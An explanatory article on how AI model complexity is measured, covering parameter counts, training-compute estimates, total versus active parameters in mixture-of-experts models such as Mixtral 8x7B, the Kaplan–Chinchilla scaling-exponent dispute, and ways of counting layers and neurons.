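# Measuring the complexity of AI models: parameters, building blocks and their growth over time

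## What is counted in a neural network, and why

The size of an AI model usually means its number of parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts, as in "a 32-billion-parameter model". People also describe a model by its building blocks, the structural parts that a designer chooses before training starts, such as how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how many are side by side. Both counts serve as stand-ins for a model's complexity, but they are easy to get wrong, partly because different papers use "parameters" and "layers" to mean different things.

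Almost all leading general-purpose models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, or neurons, loosely inspired by those in the brain. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Data enters at the first layer, each layer transforms what it receives, and the last layer produces the output. When the output is wrong, the training algorithm changes the weights a little, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

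### One small layer

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of all three inputs plus a constant, the bias. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, writes this as z = Wx + b, where x stands for the inputs, W for the grid of weights, b for the biases and z for the outputs. With made-up parameters, and with 1, 2 and 3 as the inputs, the layer might look like this:

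| | Weight on input 1 | Weight on input 2 | Weight on input 3 | Bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first result is 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 0.5 = 5. The layer has eight parameters: six weights and two biases. The zero in the second row also counts, since training could have given it another value. The inputs and results do not count, because they change with every example, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

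For networks of this type, *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) gives the number of parameters as outputs × (inputs + 1) for each layer, summed over the layers. One network in the book takes three inputs through layers of six, three and one neurons, so it has 6 × 4 + 3 × 7 + 1 × 4 = 49 parameters. A simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, is applied between the layers. It usually has no parameters, but without it the layers together would be equivalent to a single layer.

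### From one layer to a language model

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a web collection of 16.2 billion words, which the tokenizer (the program that splits the text) turned into 22.9 billion tokens. That is about 1.4 tokens per word, so using the word count in a formula that requires tokens makes the input almost 30 percent too low.

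Most of today's leading models use the transformer architecture, which turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of two-part blocks. The attention part mixes information between tokens, so that the list for "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward part then handles each token separately, through fully connected layers like the small one above, but hundreds or thousands of numbers wide. In a block of standard proportions, the feed-forward part holds two thirds of the parameters. Many papers, including the one by Kaplan and colleagues, call a whole block a "layer", so a transformer they describe as having 48 layers contains several times that many in the textbook sense.

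A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. One example is the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model that Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team released for research (*CWM*, 2025). The main alternative is the mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the feed-forward part of a block with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router. For each token, the router scores every expert, and only the few with the highest scores run. The block then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores (Jha, Li and colleagues, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, 2026).

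Some models use only part of their parameters to process each token. Their total parameters are all those they store, and their active parameters are those they use for one token. The largest models that Jha and colleagues trained had 8.5 billion total parameters and 1 billion active ones. For a model like that, an unspecified "parameter count" could mean either number, and the two differ by a factor of more than eight.

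Outsiders can check either number if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring the developer to provide the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. That is more than enough for counting, since a short program can load the weights and count them. With a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's servers, outsiders have to rely on the developer's figure or make an estimate.

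### Training compute and where the 6 comes from

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For transformers there is a rule of thumb that goes back to Kaplan and colleagues:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. In a dense model, N is the total number of parameters.

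The 6 is 2 + 4, and the 2 comes from the forward pass. When the small layer runs forward, each of its six weights multiplies one input, and the product is added to a running sum. That makes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or twelve operations in all. The twelve include the biases, since summing three products takes only two additions and adding the bias is the third. In a large layer, the biases are such a small share of the parameters that the counts per weight and per parameter are practically the same.

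The training algorithm then runs the backward pass to work out how to change the weights. This takes two calculations. One finds how the error depends on each weight, which gives the adjustment. The other finds how the error depends on each layer's inputs, which the algorithm uses to adjust the layer before it. Like the forward pass, each calculation takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so the backward pass takes about 4 operations per parameter per token. The FAIR CodeGen team gives this derivation in an appendix.

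The European Commission (2025) works through several cases in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

D includes repeated tokens because they take as much computation to process as new ones. In another case, the developer had only 61 billion tokens of text but went through them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

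The formula leaves out some of the work, and the omission that matters most is in attention. Besides multiplying by weights, the attention part compares tokens with one another, and these comparisons involve no parameters at all. Their cost per token grows with the context, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of this extra cost to the cost that 6ND covers is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width, where width means the length of the list of numbers for each token. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 48 blocks of width 1,600. With a context of 1,024 tokens the comparisons add about 5 percent, which is nothing to worry about. With a context of 131,072 tokens, roughly the maximum for the Code World Model, they would cost almost seven times as much as everything in the formula. (The Code World Model itself keeps the cost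 down by limiting some of its attention to a window of nearby tokens.)

So the rule is safe when the model's width is large compared with a twelfth of the context length. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines misstates this condition. It requires the number of parameters, rather than the width, to be well above one twelfth of the context length, and practically every language model ever trained would pass that test. The rule does become more accurate as models grow, but more slowly than the footnote implies. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) calculates that, for models of fixed proportions, the attention correction shrinks with the cube root of N, so a model eight times as large has half the correction at the same context length.

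Two counting conventions cause larger errors than one might expect. The first concerns a multiplication and the addition that follows it, which some sources count as one operation, halving the figure. *Estimation*, the documentation from Epoch AI, which keeps the best-known database of AI models, counts the pair as two FLOP to match how chipmakers usually state speeds. The second concerns the embedding table, which holds the initial list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Looking up a row takes essentially no arithmetic, so Kaplan and colleagues leave these parameters out of N, though they can be a large share of the total in a small model with a large vocabulary.

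A developer with records of chip use can also calculate C without the formula, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization, which is the fraction of that peak the chips achieved. One image generator in the Commission's annex took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and an assumed 50 percent utilization, that gives about 10²³ FLOP. Utilization is typically between 30 and 50 percent for large training runs, but the figure used is often a guess, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the details are available.

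### Four uses, and the counts they need

People use these counts to predict how well a model will perform, to estimate what it costs, to describe progress in the field and to judge risk. Each use may need a different count.

Parameter counts gained their reputation because they can be used to predict a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next token. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and found that doubling the parameter count cut the loss by about 5 percent when neither data nor compute was the bottleneck. At a fixed parameter count, the network's shape, including its number of blocks, hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide blocks came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower blocks, the shape used in GPT-2.

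Those were dense models, however, in which total and active parameters are the same. Jha and colleagues compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters and the same amount of training data, and therefore about the same compute. The mixture-of-experts models did better when they saw the training text only once. When they saw it 32 times, they did worse than the dense models because they overfitted, which means that they learned the training text too closely and predicted new text badly. The overfitting tracked total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters suffered about as much from repetition as mixture-of-experts models with 80 million active parameters, and its results fell between those of one with 158 million total parameters and one with 244 million. These models are small by current standards, but the pattern held at all three sizes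 tested, up to 1 billion active parameters. Anyone predicting a mixture-of-experts model's performance from its size therefore needs to know how often the training data repeats before choosing between total and active parameters.

Some researchers try several counts. *Think Fast* (2026) measures how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning. It plots the results of open-weight models against total parameters, active parameters, number of layers and the compute used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

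Memory depends on total parameters, since the machine has to hold every expert, including those that the current token does not use. Arithmetic depends mostly on active parameters, at about 2 operations per parameter for each input or output token. The 8.5-billion-parameter mixture above thus needs roughly the memory of a dense model of 8.5 billion parameters and roughly the arithmetic of one with 1 billion. Memory also depends on the number of bits per parameter. At the common 16 bits, the 32 billion parameters of the Code World Model fill 64 gigabytes. Meta's team fits the model on a single 80-gigabyte chip by quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits without changing the number of parameters.

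To describe progress, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* tracks parameters, dataset size and training compute for more than 3,000 models. Epoch AI's headline finding is that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling in a little under six months. Unlike a parameter count, training compute reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data. According to Bengio and colleagues, however, the gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinements after the first stage of training and from extra computation when the model is in use, and less from making models larger. A parameter count reflects neither of these sources of improvement. Training compute reflects the refinements if the later stages of training are counted, but it leaves out the computation during use.

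Measures of complexity can have legal consequences when they are used to judge risk. The European Union relies on training compute: more than 10²³ FLOP is one criterion for classifying a model as general-purpose, and a higher threshold can classify it as carrying systemic risk. Developers typically use about 10²³ FLOP to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the amount varies widely. The smallest model in the annex to the guidelines has 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The 3.8-billion-parameter model from the worked example is more than six times as large but took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Only the smaller model therefore exceeds the compute threshold, although a limit of one billion parameters would have included only the larger one.

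## How to count a model's parameters

Developers of open-weight models normally publish a configuration file that lists the number of blocks, their width, the vocabulary size and other settings. These numbers are enough to calculate the parameter count by hand, usually to within one or two percent. Calculating it by hand is useful even when a program could count the downloaded weights, because it shows where the parameters are and which ones a published figure leaves out.

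### A dense transformer: GPT-3

Let d be the model's width, the length of each token's list. A block of the classic transformer has six large grids of weights, or matrices. Four belong to the attention part, each with d inputs and d outputs, so they hold 4d² parameters. Three of the four turn a token's list into a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the other token's value it receives, and the last matrix processes the result. The feed-forward part has two matrices, one that expands the list from d numbers to 4d and one that shrinks it back. They hold 4d² parameters each, or 8d² together. A block therefore has 12d² parameters, and for a model with L blocks:

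N ≈ 12 × L × d²

Kaplan and colleagues define model size by this formula. It omits the biases and the parameters of the normalization steps, which rescale the lists inside each block. Both sets of parameters are negligible in a large model. The embedding table, which has d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, has to be added separately.

OpenAI's GPT-3 is now mainly of historical interest, but its regular design makes it a convenient example. It has 96 blocks, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). It uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and learns a list of numbers for each position in the context.

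| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 12 × 96 × 12,288² | 173.9 billion |
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 12,288 | 0.62 billion |
| Position embeddings | 2,048 × 12,288 | 0.03 billion |
| Total | | 174.6 billion |

The published figure is 175.0 billion. Biases and normalization would add only about 0.015 billion, so the remaining 0.2 percent is probably rounding.

The smallest model in the same paper has 12 blocks of width 768. The blocks contain 84.9 million parameters and the embeddings 40.2 million, for a total of 125.1 million, which matches the published 125 million. Embeddings make up almost a third of this model's parameters, compared with less than half a percent of GPT-3's.

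Configurations sometimes contain misprints. Attention works in parallel units called heads, and in six of the paper's eight models the number of heads times the size of each head equals the model's width. The 13-billion-parameter model has 40 heads of 128 numbers, which makes 5,120, but its printed width is 5,140. The 1.3-billion-parameter model is listed with a width of 2,048 and 24 heads of 128, which would make 3,072. With 24 heads that size, it would have about 1.5 billion parameters, so the number of heads is probably the mistake.

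### A mixture of experts: Mixtral 8x7B

Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, has 32 blocks of width 4,096 (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). Each block has 8 experts, and a router picks 2 of them for each token.

Besides accounting for the experts, the GPT-3 formula needs two changes for Mixtral. Mixtral's feed-forward networks use a design called SwiGLU, which has three matrices instead of two. The network applies two of them to the input, multiplies the results together, and uses the third to map the product back to width d. Mixtral also has 32 heads for queries but only 8 for keys and values, so the key and value matrices are each a quarter of the usual size, and attention takes 2.5d² parameters per block instead of 4d².

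With E experts per block, each with an inner width of w, and with a standing for the attention factor (4 in the classic design, 2.5 here), the count is:

Total ≈ L × (a × d² + 3 × E × d × w) + embeddings

The formula gives the number of active parameters if E is replaced with the number of experts that run for each token. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) gives equivalent formulas with a = 4 and without embeddings. Mixtral's experts have an inner width of 14,336, and its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, with separate tables for input and output.

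| Part of Mixtral 8x7B | Calculation of the total | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 × 3 × 8 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 45.1 | 11.3 |
| Attention | 32 × 2.5 × 4,096² | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Embeddings | 2 × 32,000 × 4,096 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Routers | 32 × 8 × 4,096 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Sum | | 46.7 | 12.9 |

Jiang and colleagues round these to 47 and 13 billion.

Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters, though its name suggests 8 × 7 = 56 billion. The 7B comes from Mistral 7B, an earlier dense model with the same architecture except that it has one feed-forward network per block where Mixtral has eight, called experts. One expert from each of the 32 blocks makes 5.6 billion parameters. Attention and embeddings add 1.6 billion, which brings the total to 7.2 billion, the size of Mistral 7B. Eight complete copies of Mistral 7B would have 58 billion parameters, but Mixtral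 has only one set of attention and embedding parameters. Its total is therefore 8 × 5.6 + 1.6, which is 46.7 billion when calculated from unrounded figures.

*Aurora* (2023), a paper on adapting Mixtral to Chinese, wrongly describes the model as eight experts with 7 billion parameters each. Mixtral has 256 experts, eight in each of its 32 blocks, and each expert has 176 million parameters.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a more subtle mistake. It gives the right total but divides it into about 5 billion parameters for attention and 42 billion for the experts. That would make 5 + 2 × 5.25 = 15.5 billion active parameters, although the guide puts the sum at 13 billion. The correct split follows from the two published counts. The total includes six more experts per block than the active count, so one expert per block, summed across all blocks, has (47 − 13) / 6 ≈ 5.7 billion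 parameters. Subtracting two of those from the 13 billion active parameters leaves about 1.7 billion for everything that all tokens share. The same method works for any mixture-of-experts model whose developer gives both parameter counts and the numbers of experts.

### The same calculation for a 2026 model

Mistral AI released Mistral Small 4 in March 2026. The configuration that NVIDIA documents for the Mistral 4 architecture has 36 blocks of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Each block has 128 experts, of which 4 run for each token, plus a shared expert that always runs. Each expert has an inner width of 2,048.

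The experts have 36 × 3 × 129 × 4,096 × 2,048 = 116.9 billion parameters, and the two embedding tables add 1.07 billion. Attention has about 1.0 billion, compared with 2.4 billion in the classic design, because it passes its queries, keys and values through narrow intermediate lists. The routers add 0.02 billion, bringing the total to 119.0 billion. The active parameters are those of five experts per block plus all the parameters outside the experts, or 6.6 billion.

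NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) lists 119 billion total parameters and 6.5 billion active ones, although the "A6B" in the name implies 6 billion active. Different counting conventions could easily produce this gap. The active count falls to 6.1 billion without the input table, where each token only looks up one row, and to 5.6 billion without the output table as well. The model also has parameters for reading images, which the language model's configuration does not cover.

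In models like this, nearly all the parameters are in the experts, so the expert term alone is a good quick estimate. *DeepSeek V4*, a set of technical notes on a Chinese model family, collects the configuration values for the smaller version, V4-Flash. With those values, the expert term comes to 278 billion parameters, compared with a published total of 284 billion.

The estimate is too high if the experts take less than the full width as input. The model card *Kimi K3*, for a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists a width of 7,168, an inner expert width of 3,072, and 896 experts in each of 92 blocks (one more block is dense). These figures give an estimate of 5.4 trillion parameters, almost twice the 2.8 trillion on the card. The estimate is too high because the model compresses each token's list of numbers to half its length, which the card lists as a "latent" dimension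 of 3,584, before passing it to the experts. With 3,584 in place of 7,168, the estimate for the experts is 2.7 trillion.

### Total or active

Developers who want to show efficiency tend to cite active parameters. Jiang and colleagues report that Mixtral matches or beats Meta's Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks with a fifth as many active parameters. They also acknowledge that Mixtral is only a third smaller in total parameters. Their terminology can mislead as well, because they call the total the "sparse" parameter count, which sounds like the smaller of the two.

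SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026) reports that V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, the same as Mixtral, but its total is six times Mixtral's. Ratios that involve a parameter count can be just as ambiguous. Jha and colleagues note that rules about training tokens per parameter often don't specify which parameters to count. They used about 20 tokens per active parameter, which is only 2.4 per total parameter for their largest mixture-of-experts model.

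The active count also applies to only one token at a time. Different tokens go to different experts, so even a short text uses far more of the model. If Mixtral's router chose experts evenly and independently, each expert would have a 3 in 4 chance of not being used for a given token and a 1 percent chance of not being used for any of 16 tokens, so 16 tokens would use about 99 percent of the experts. Real routing is somewhat more repetitive. In the middle block that Jiang and colleagues examined, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert about 23 to 28 percent of the time, depending on the kind of text, against 12.5 percent by chance. Even so, a whole paragraph would use far more than 13 billion of Mixtral's parameters.

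Reporting both total and active parameters helps, but models that match on both counts can still differ in design. Liew and colleagues trained models with the same total and active parameters but differently sized experts. In one comparison, a model that ran 4 of its 64 larger experts had about 1 percent higher loss than one that ran 8 of its 128 smaller experts.

### With or without embeddings

Kaplan and colleagues left out embeddings partly because a lookup takes little arithmetic and partly because leaving them out made it easier to predict a model's loss from its size. When they counted embeddings, loss seemed to depend on the number of blocks as well as on size, but without embeddings, models of different depths fell on a single line, except for those with fewer than two blocks or extreme proportions.

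But a model uses the vocabulary twice. At the end it scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, which takes a full multiplication by a matrix as large as the embedding table. Many models, including those of Kaplan and colleagues, reuse the input table as this matrix. Such a model stores only one table, but the output multiplication uses every parameter in it. When N is used to estimate training compute, it should therefore include the output table even if it excludes the input table. In the smallest GPT-3 model, this raises N from 84.9 to 123.5 million, so the non-embedding count would understate training compute by almost a third. In GPT-3 itself the difference is 0.4 percent.

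Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, prefer the total for another reason: embeddings are learned too, and several studies have found meaningful structure in them. The total seems right for a general description of a model's size. The non-embedding count is better for comparing the blocks of models with different vocabularies, if the author labels it. Brown and colleagues use both counts in one paper. Their list of models gives all trainable parameters, while their graph of loss against compute leaves out embeddings.

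### Shared and looped layers

Some designs go beyond reusing a table at both ends and share whole blocks. A looped model sends each token through the same block several times. If a block of 100 million parameters runs four times, the model stores 100 million parameters but does the arithmetic of 400 million. The number of passes can vary. *Tying the Loop* (Jaggi, 2026) describes Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that improves when its core runs more times during use.

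Memory use depends on the number of unique parameters, each counted once. In the formula C = 6ND, N must count each parameter every time it is used. For performance, a model's effective size is somewhere between these two counts, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. Ouro, another looped family that Jaggi describes, has models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion unique parameters that match ordinary transformers of 4 and 8 billion. But a later study that Jaggi cites found that each extra pass through a shared block contributes substantially less than an extra block with its own parameters.

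In Jaggi's own experiments, each group of four consecutive blocks shares one set of experts, while every block keeps its own attention and router. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, this cut the total by as much as 52 percent with almost no loss of quality, and each token still went through as many experts as before. A trend line based on total parameters would show the model shrinking by about half, though its behavior hardly changed. Counting unique parameters is still the best default, since anyone can get that count from the downloaded file, but it should be given together with the number of times the model uses the shared parameters.

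### Adapters and precision

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA, places two thin matrices next to a large one. If the large matrix has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and the short side of each thin matrix is 16, the adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8 percent of the 16.8 million in the large matrix. After training, the developer can multiply the thin matrices together and add the result to the large one, which leaves the model with as many parameters as before. The base model and the adapter are best reported separately, so that the count doesn't depend on whether they have been merged. Some looped models use the same large matrix on every pass but a different adapter each time, so those adapters can't be merged into it. In papers on fine-tuning, "trainable parameters"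 often means the adapter alone, which can make a model look a hundred times smaller than it is.

Quantization changes a model's file size but not its parameter count. Mixtral, for example, takes up 93 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 23 at 4 bits. Estimating the parameter count from the file size therefore requires knowing the precision, and the result is still approximate because compressed files contain extra scaling factors and often keep some parts at higher precision. A simple script that counts the numbers in the file can also be wrong, because some formats pack two 4-bit parameters into one byte or eight into a 32-bit integer. The script then reports half or an eighth of the real count.

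It is simpler to count a 4-bit parameter like any other and state its precision, although one could argue that it should count for less because it can take only 16 values. A parameter seems to use little of its precision to store facts. Jaggi reports that models in the Ouro team's memorization tests held only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whether or not they were looped.

### How a counting choice changed a scaling law

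One of these conventions contributed to a well-known disagreement about how large a language model should be for a given amount of compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as a developer's compute budget C grows, the best model size grows as C to the power 0.73 and the amount of training data as C to the power 0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of 0.50 for both, in a study usually called Chinchilla after the model they trained. With a thousand times the compute, a developer following the 2020 rule would make the model 155 times as large and use 6.5 times as much data, while one following the 2022 rule would increase both about 32 times.

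The earlier rule influenced the size of GPT-3, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter, while the usual recommendation after Hoffmann's study was about 20 tokens per parameter.

Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues left out embeddings and studied small models. Their argument starts from how the two kinds of parameters grow. In models of fixed proportions, the number of blocks rises in step with the width d. The blocks' parameters, 12 × L × d², then grow as d³, while the embeddings grow only as d. From the models in Hoffmann's study, Pearce and Song estimate:

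Total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the non-embedding count. The two parts are equal when N is about 10 million. At 1 billion, embeddings add less than 5 percent.

If Hoffmann's rule is correct, total parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. In very small models, almost all the parameters are embeddings, so the total grows as d, and the data should too. The non-embedding parameters grow as d³. Compute without embeddings is 6 times their product with the data, so it grows as d³ × d = d⁴. Non-embedding parameters therefore grow as compute to the power 3/4. A researcher who studied only tiny models and left out their embeddings would measure an exponent of 0.75, even though the exponent for total parameters is 0.50.

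Only some of Kaplan and colleagues' models were in this regime, since the largest had 1.5 billion parameters. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate 20 models across the same range of sizes. Without embeddings, the fitted exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which of two published sets of constants they used. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters and got exponents of 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without. The match is close, but models this small consist mostly of embeddings when the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the result is nearly what the arithmetic above requires. The evidence for the rest of the range comes from the simulation.

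Porian and colleagues have a rival explanation in which counting is only one of several causes. They ran more than 900 training runs on two datasets, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They began with a close imitation of the 2020 method and then corrected it step by step:

| Method | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
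| Output layer included in the count | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered over each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with settings tuned for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The learning rate sets how much training adjusts the parameters, and it rises gradually during an initial period called the warmup. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models with small compute budgets had barely finished the warmup when their compute ran out. They needed extra data to get past it, which made the best model size look too small at low budgets and its growth with budget look too steep.

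The imitation starts at about 0.85 because the raw result in the 2020 paper was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73 after correcting for an unsuitable batch size, the amount of text processed between parameter updates. Pearce and Song explain only the corrected figure, and Porian and colleagues criticize them for missing the warmup problem. When Porian and colleagues combined well-tuned settings with the old count and the old warmup, they got 0.72. In their account, counting and warmup together explain the gap between 0.72 and 0.50, whereas Pearce and Song attribute all of it to counting, based on their simulation.

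Porian and colleagues have the better evidence on how much each cause contributed, because they changed the warmup in real training runs at roughly the scale of the original study, with about a thousand times the compute that Pearce and Song used. Still, correcting the parameter count is the largest single step in their table, accounting for 38 to 48 percent of the total drop, although that share might differ if they had made the corrections in another order. The two teams agree that a mismatch between the learning-rate schedule and the length of training, which was Hoffmann's explanation, has little effect on the exponent.

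Scaling studies continued to count parameters inconsistently after the dispute ended. Pearce and Song list seven later studies that leave out embeddings and three that include them. The exponents from the two groups are not directly comparable unless the models are large.

### A checklist for published counts

- **Is the figure total or active?** In a name like "119B A6B", the number after the A is the active count. A name like "8x7B" gives neither.
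- **Which tables does it include?** Look for the input embeddings and for a separate output table, especially if the model has less than about a billion parameters.
- **Does it cover more than the language model?** NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* (2025) breaks down the 675 billion parameters of Mistral Large 3 into 673 billion for language and 2.5 billion for an image encoder. The encoder is also part of the 41 billion active parameters.
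- **Does any part run more than once per token?** If so, find out whether the figure counts unique parameters or uses.
- **Does it describe the whole model or an adapter?** "Trainable parameters" is the phrase to check.
- **Did someone derive it from a file size?** Then it is only as good as their assumption about precision.
- **Can the configuration reproduce it?** A gap of a few percent usually comes from embeddings or an unusual attention design. A factor of two suggests a misread dimension, as with Kimi K3.

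## How to count a model's building blocks

GPT-3 has 96 blocks, 576 large weight matrices, 9,216 attention heads or 4.7 million neurons, depending on what counts as a building block. Each parameter is a single number, but building blocks vary in size, and a designer can split one into four or merge four into one without changing the parameter count. A count of building blocks therefore means little without its unit, and a trend measured in one unit may not appear in another.

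### Neurons

A neuron is one output of a layer, usually after a nonlinear function. The best-known estimate of growth in the number of neurons comes from the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*. Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville wrote that neural networks had doubled in size about every 2.4 years since the introduction of hidden neurons, which lie between the input and the output. They expected that, at that pace, networks would not have as many neurons as the human brain until at least the 2050s.

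Their chart shows 20 networks, from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 to GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier of 2014. GoogLeNet has more than a million neurons, far fewer than the ten million or more in a frog, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review article. The chart gives Rosenblatt's network a single neuron, which the review identifies as an error. An error at the start of a series can greatly change the estimated growth rate. Growing from one neuron to a million in 56 years takes 20 doublings, or one every 2.8 years, while growing from 1,000 neurons to a million takes ten, or one every 5.6 years. A line fitted to all 20 networks would depend less on the first one, but correcting the error would still change it.

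The choice of what to count as a neuron causes a bigger problem than the error. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. It has several thousand filters and fewer than 10 million parameters. It reaches a million neurons on the chart only because each position of each filter counts as a separate neuron.

A transformer also reuses its weights, applying the same feed-forward part to every token. Each of GPT-3's 96 feed-forward parts has 4 × 12,288 = 49,152 neurons in its wide inner layer, for a total of 4.7 million. If every position counts separately, as in GoogLeNet, a full context of 2,048 tokens gives 9.7 billion. The textbook's trend, doubling every 2.4 years from one million in 2014, would give about 6 million by 2020, which is close to the first count but less than a thousandth of the second.

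Comparisons with brains depend just as much on how neurons are counted. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 6.7 million feed-forward neurons if each is counted once, fewer than a frog has. Counting each neuron once for every token in the model's full context of 131,072 tokens gives almost 900 billion, about ten times as many as a human brain has.

### Layers

Layer counts are easier to find because developers publish them for nearly every open-weight model. The table includes Qwen3.5-397B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model's configuration appears in its Hugging Face model card, *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*.

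| Model | Year | Published layers | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 60 million |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 152 | 60 million |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 175 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 126 | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61 | 671 billion |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 60 | 397 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 93 | 2.8 trillion |

AlexNet and ResNet-152 are image classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. ResNet-152 was the deepest ImageNet model in the 2015 Microsoft paper that introduced the ResNet design. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, depth grew 19-fold while the number of parameters hardly changed. Kimi K3 has about as many layers as GPT-3 but 16 times as many parameters, most of them in its experts. Depth has not grown exponentially across these models. If it had kept growing at the rate from AlexNet to ResNet-152, networks would now have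 millions of layers.

The published numbers also mix two units. ResNet's 152 is the number of layers with weights, made up of 50 blocks of three convolutions each and one layer at either end. GPT-3's 96 is the number of blocks, and each block passes a token through four layers of weights in succession, counting the parallel query, key and value matrices as one. GPT-3 therefore has 96 blocks to ResNet's 50 and about 384 layers to ResNet's 152, so it is deeper in either unit, although its number in the table is smaller. Converting the other models' numbers to layers doesn't produce an exponential trend either. Llama 3.1 405B has about 504 layers, and DeepSeek-V3, whose attention has an extra step, has about 305.

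*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* notes that there is no consensus on how to define a network's depth. Logistic regression, which passes one weighted sum through an S-shaped function, has a depth of one if the whole calculation counts as a single step, but three if multiplication, addition and the S-shaped function count as separate steps. For a transformer, the most practical measure of depth is the number of blocks, as long as one calls them blocks.

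Blocks in the same model can differ, too. Of Qwen3.5-397B's 60 layers, only 15 use ordinary attention (with an added gate). The other 45 use Gated DeltaNet, which needs less computation and keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. In a looped model, the number of layers depends on whether you count each repeated pass through a block separately. Jaggi trained a small model that ran a pair of blocks 16 times in a row, so it was 32 layers deep but had only two layers' worth of attention and expert weights. It had 65 million parameters and a loss of 3.65, while a version with 32 separate blocks had 488 million parameters and a loss of 3.43.

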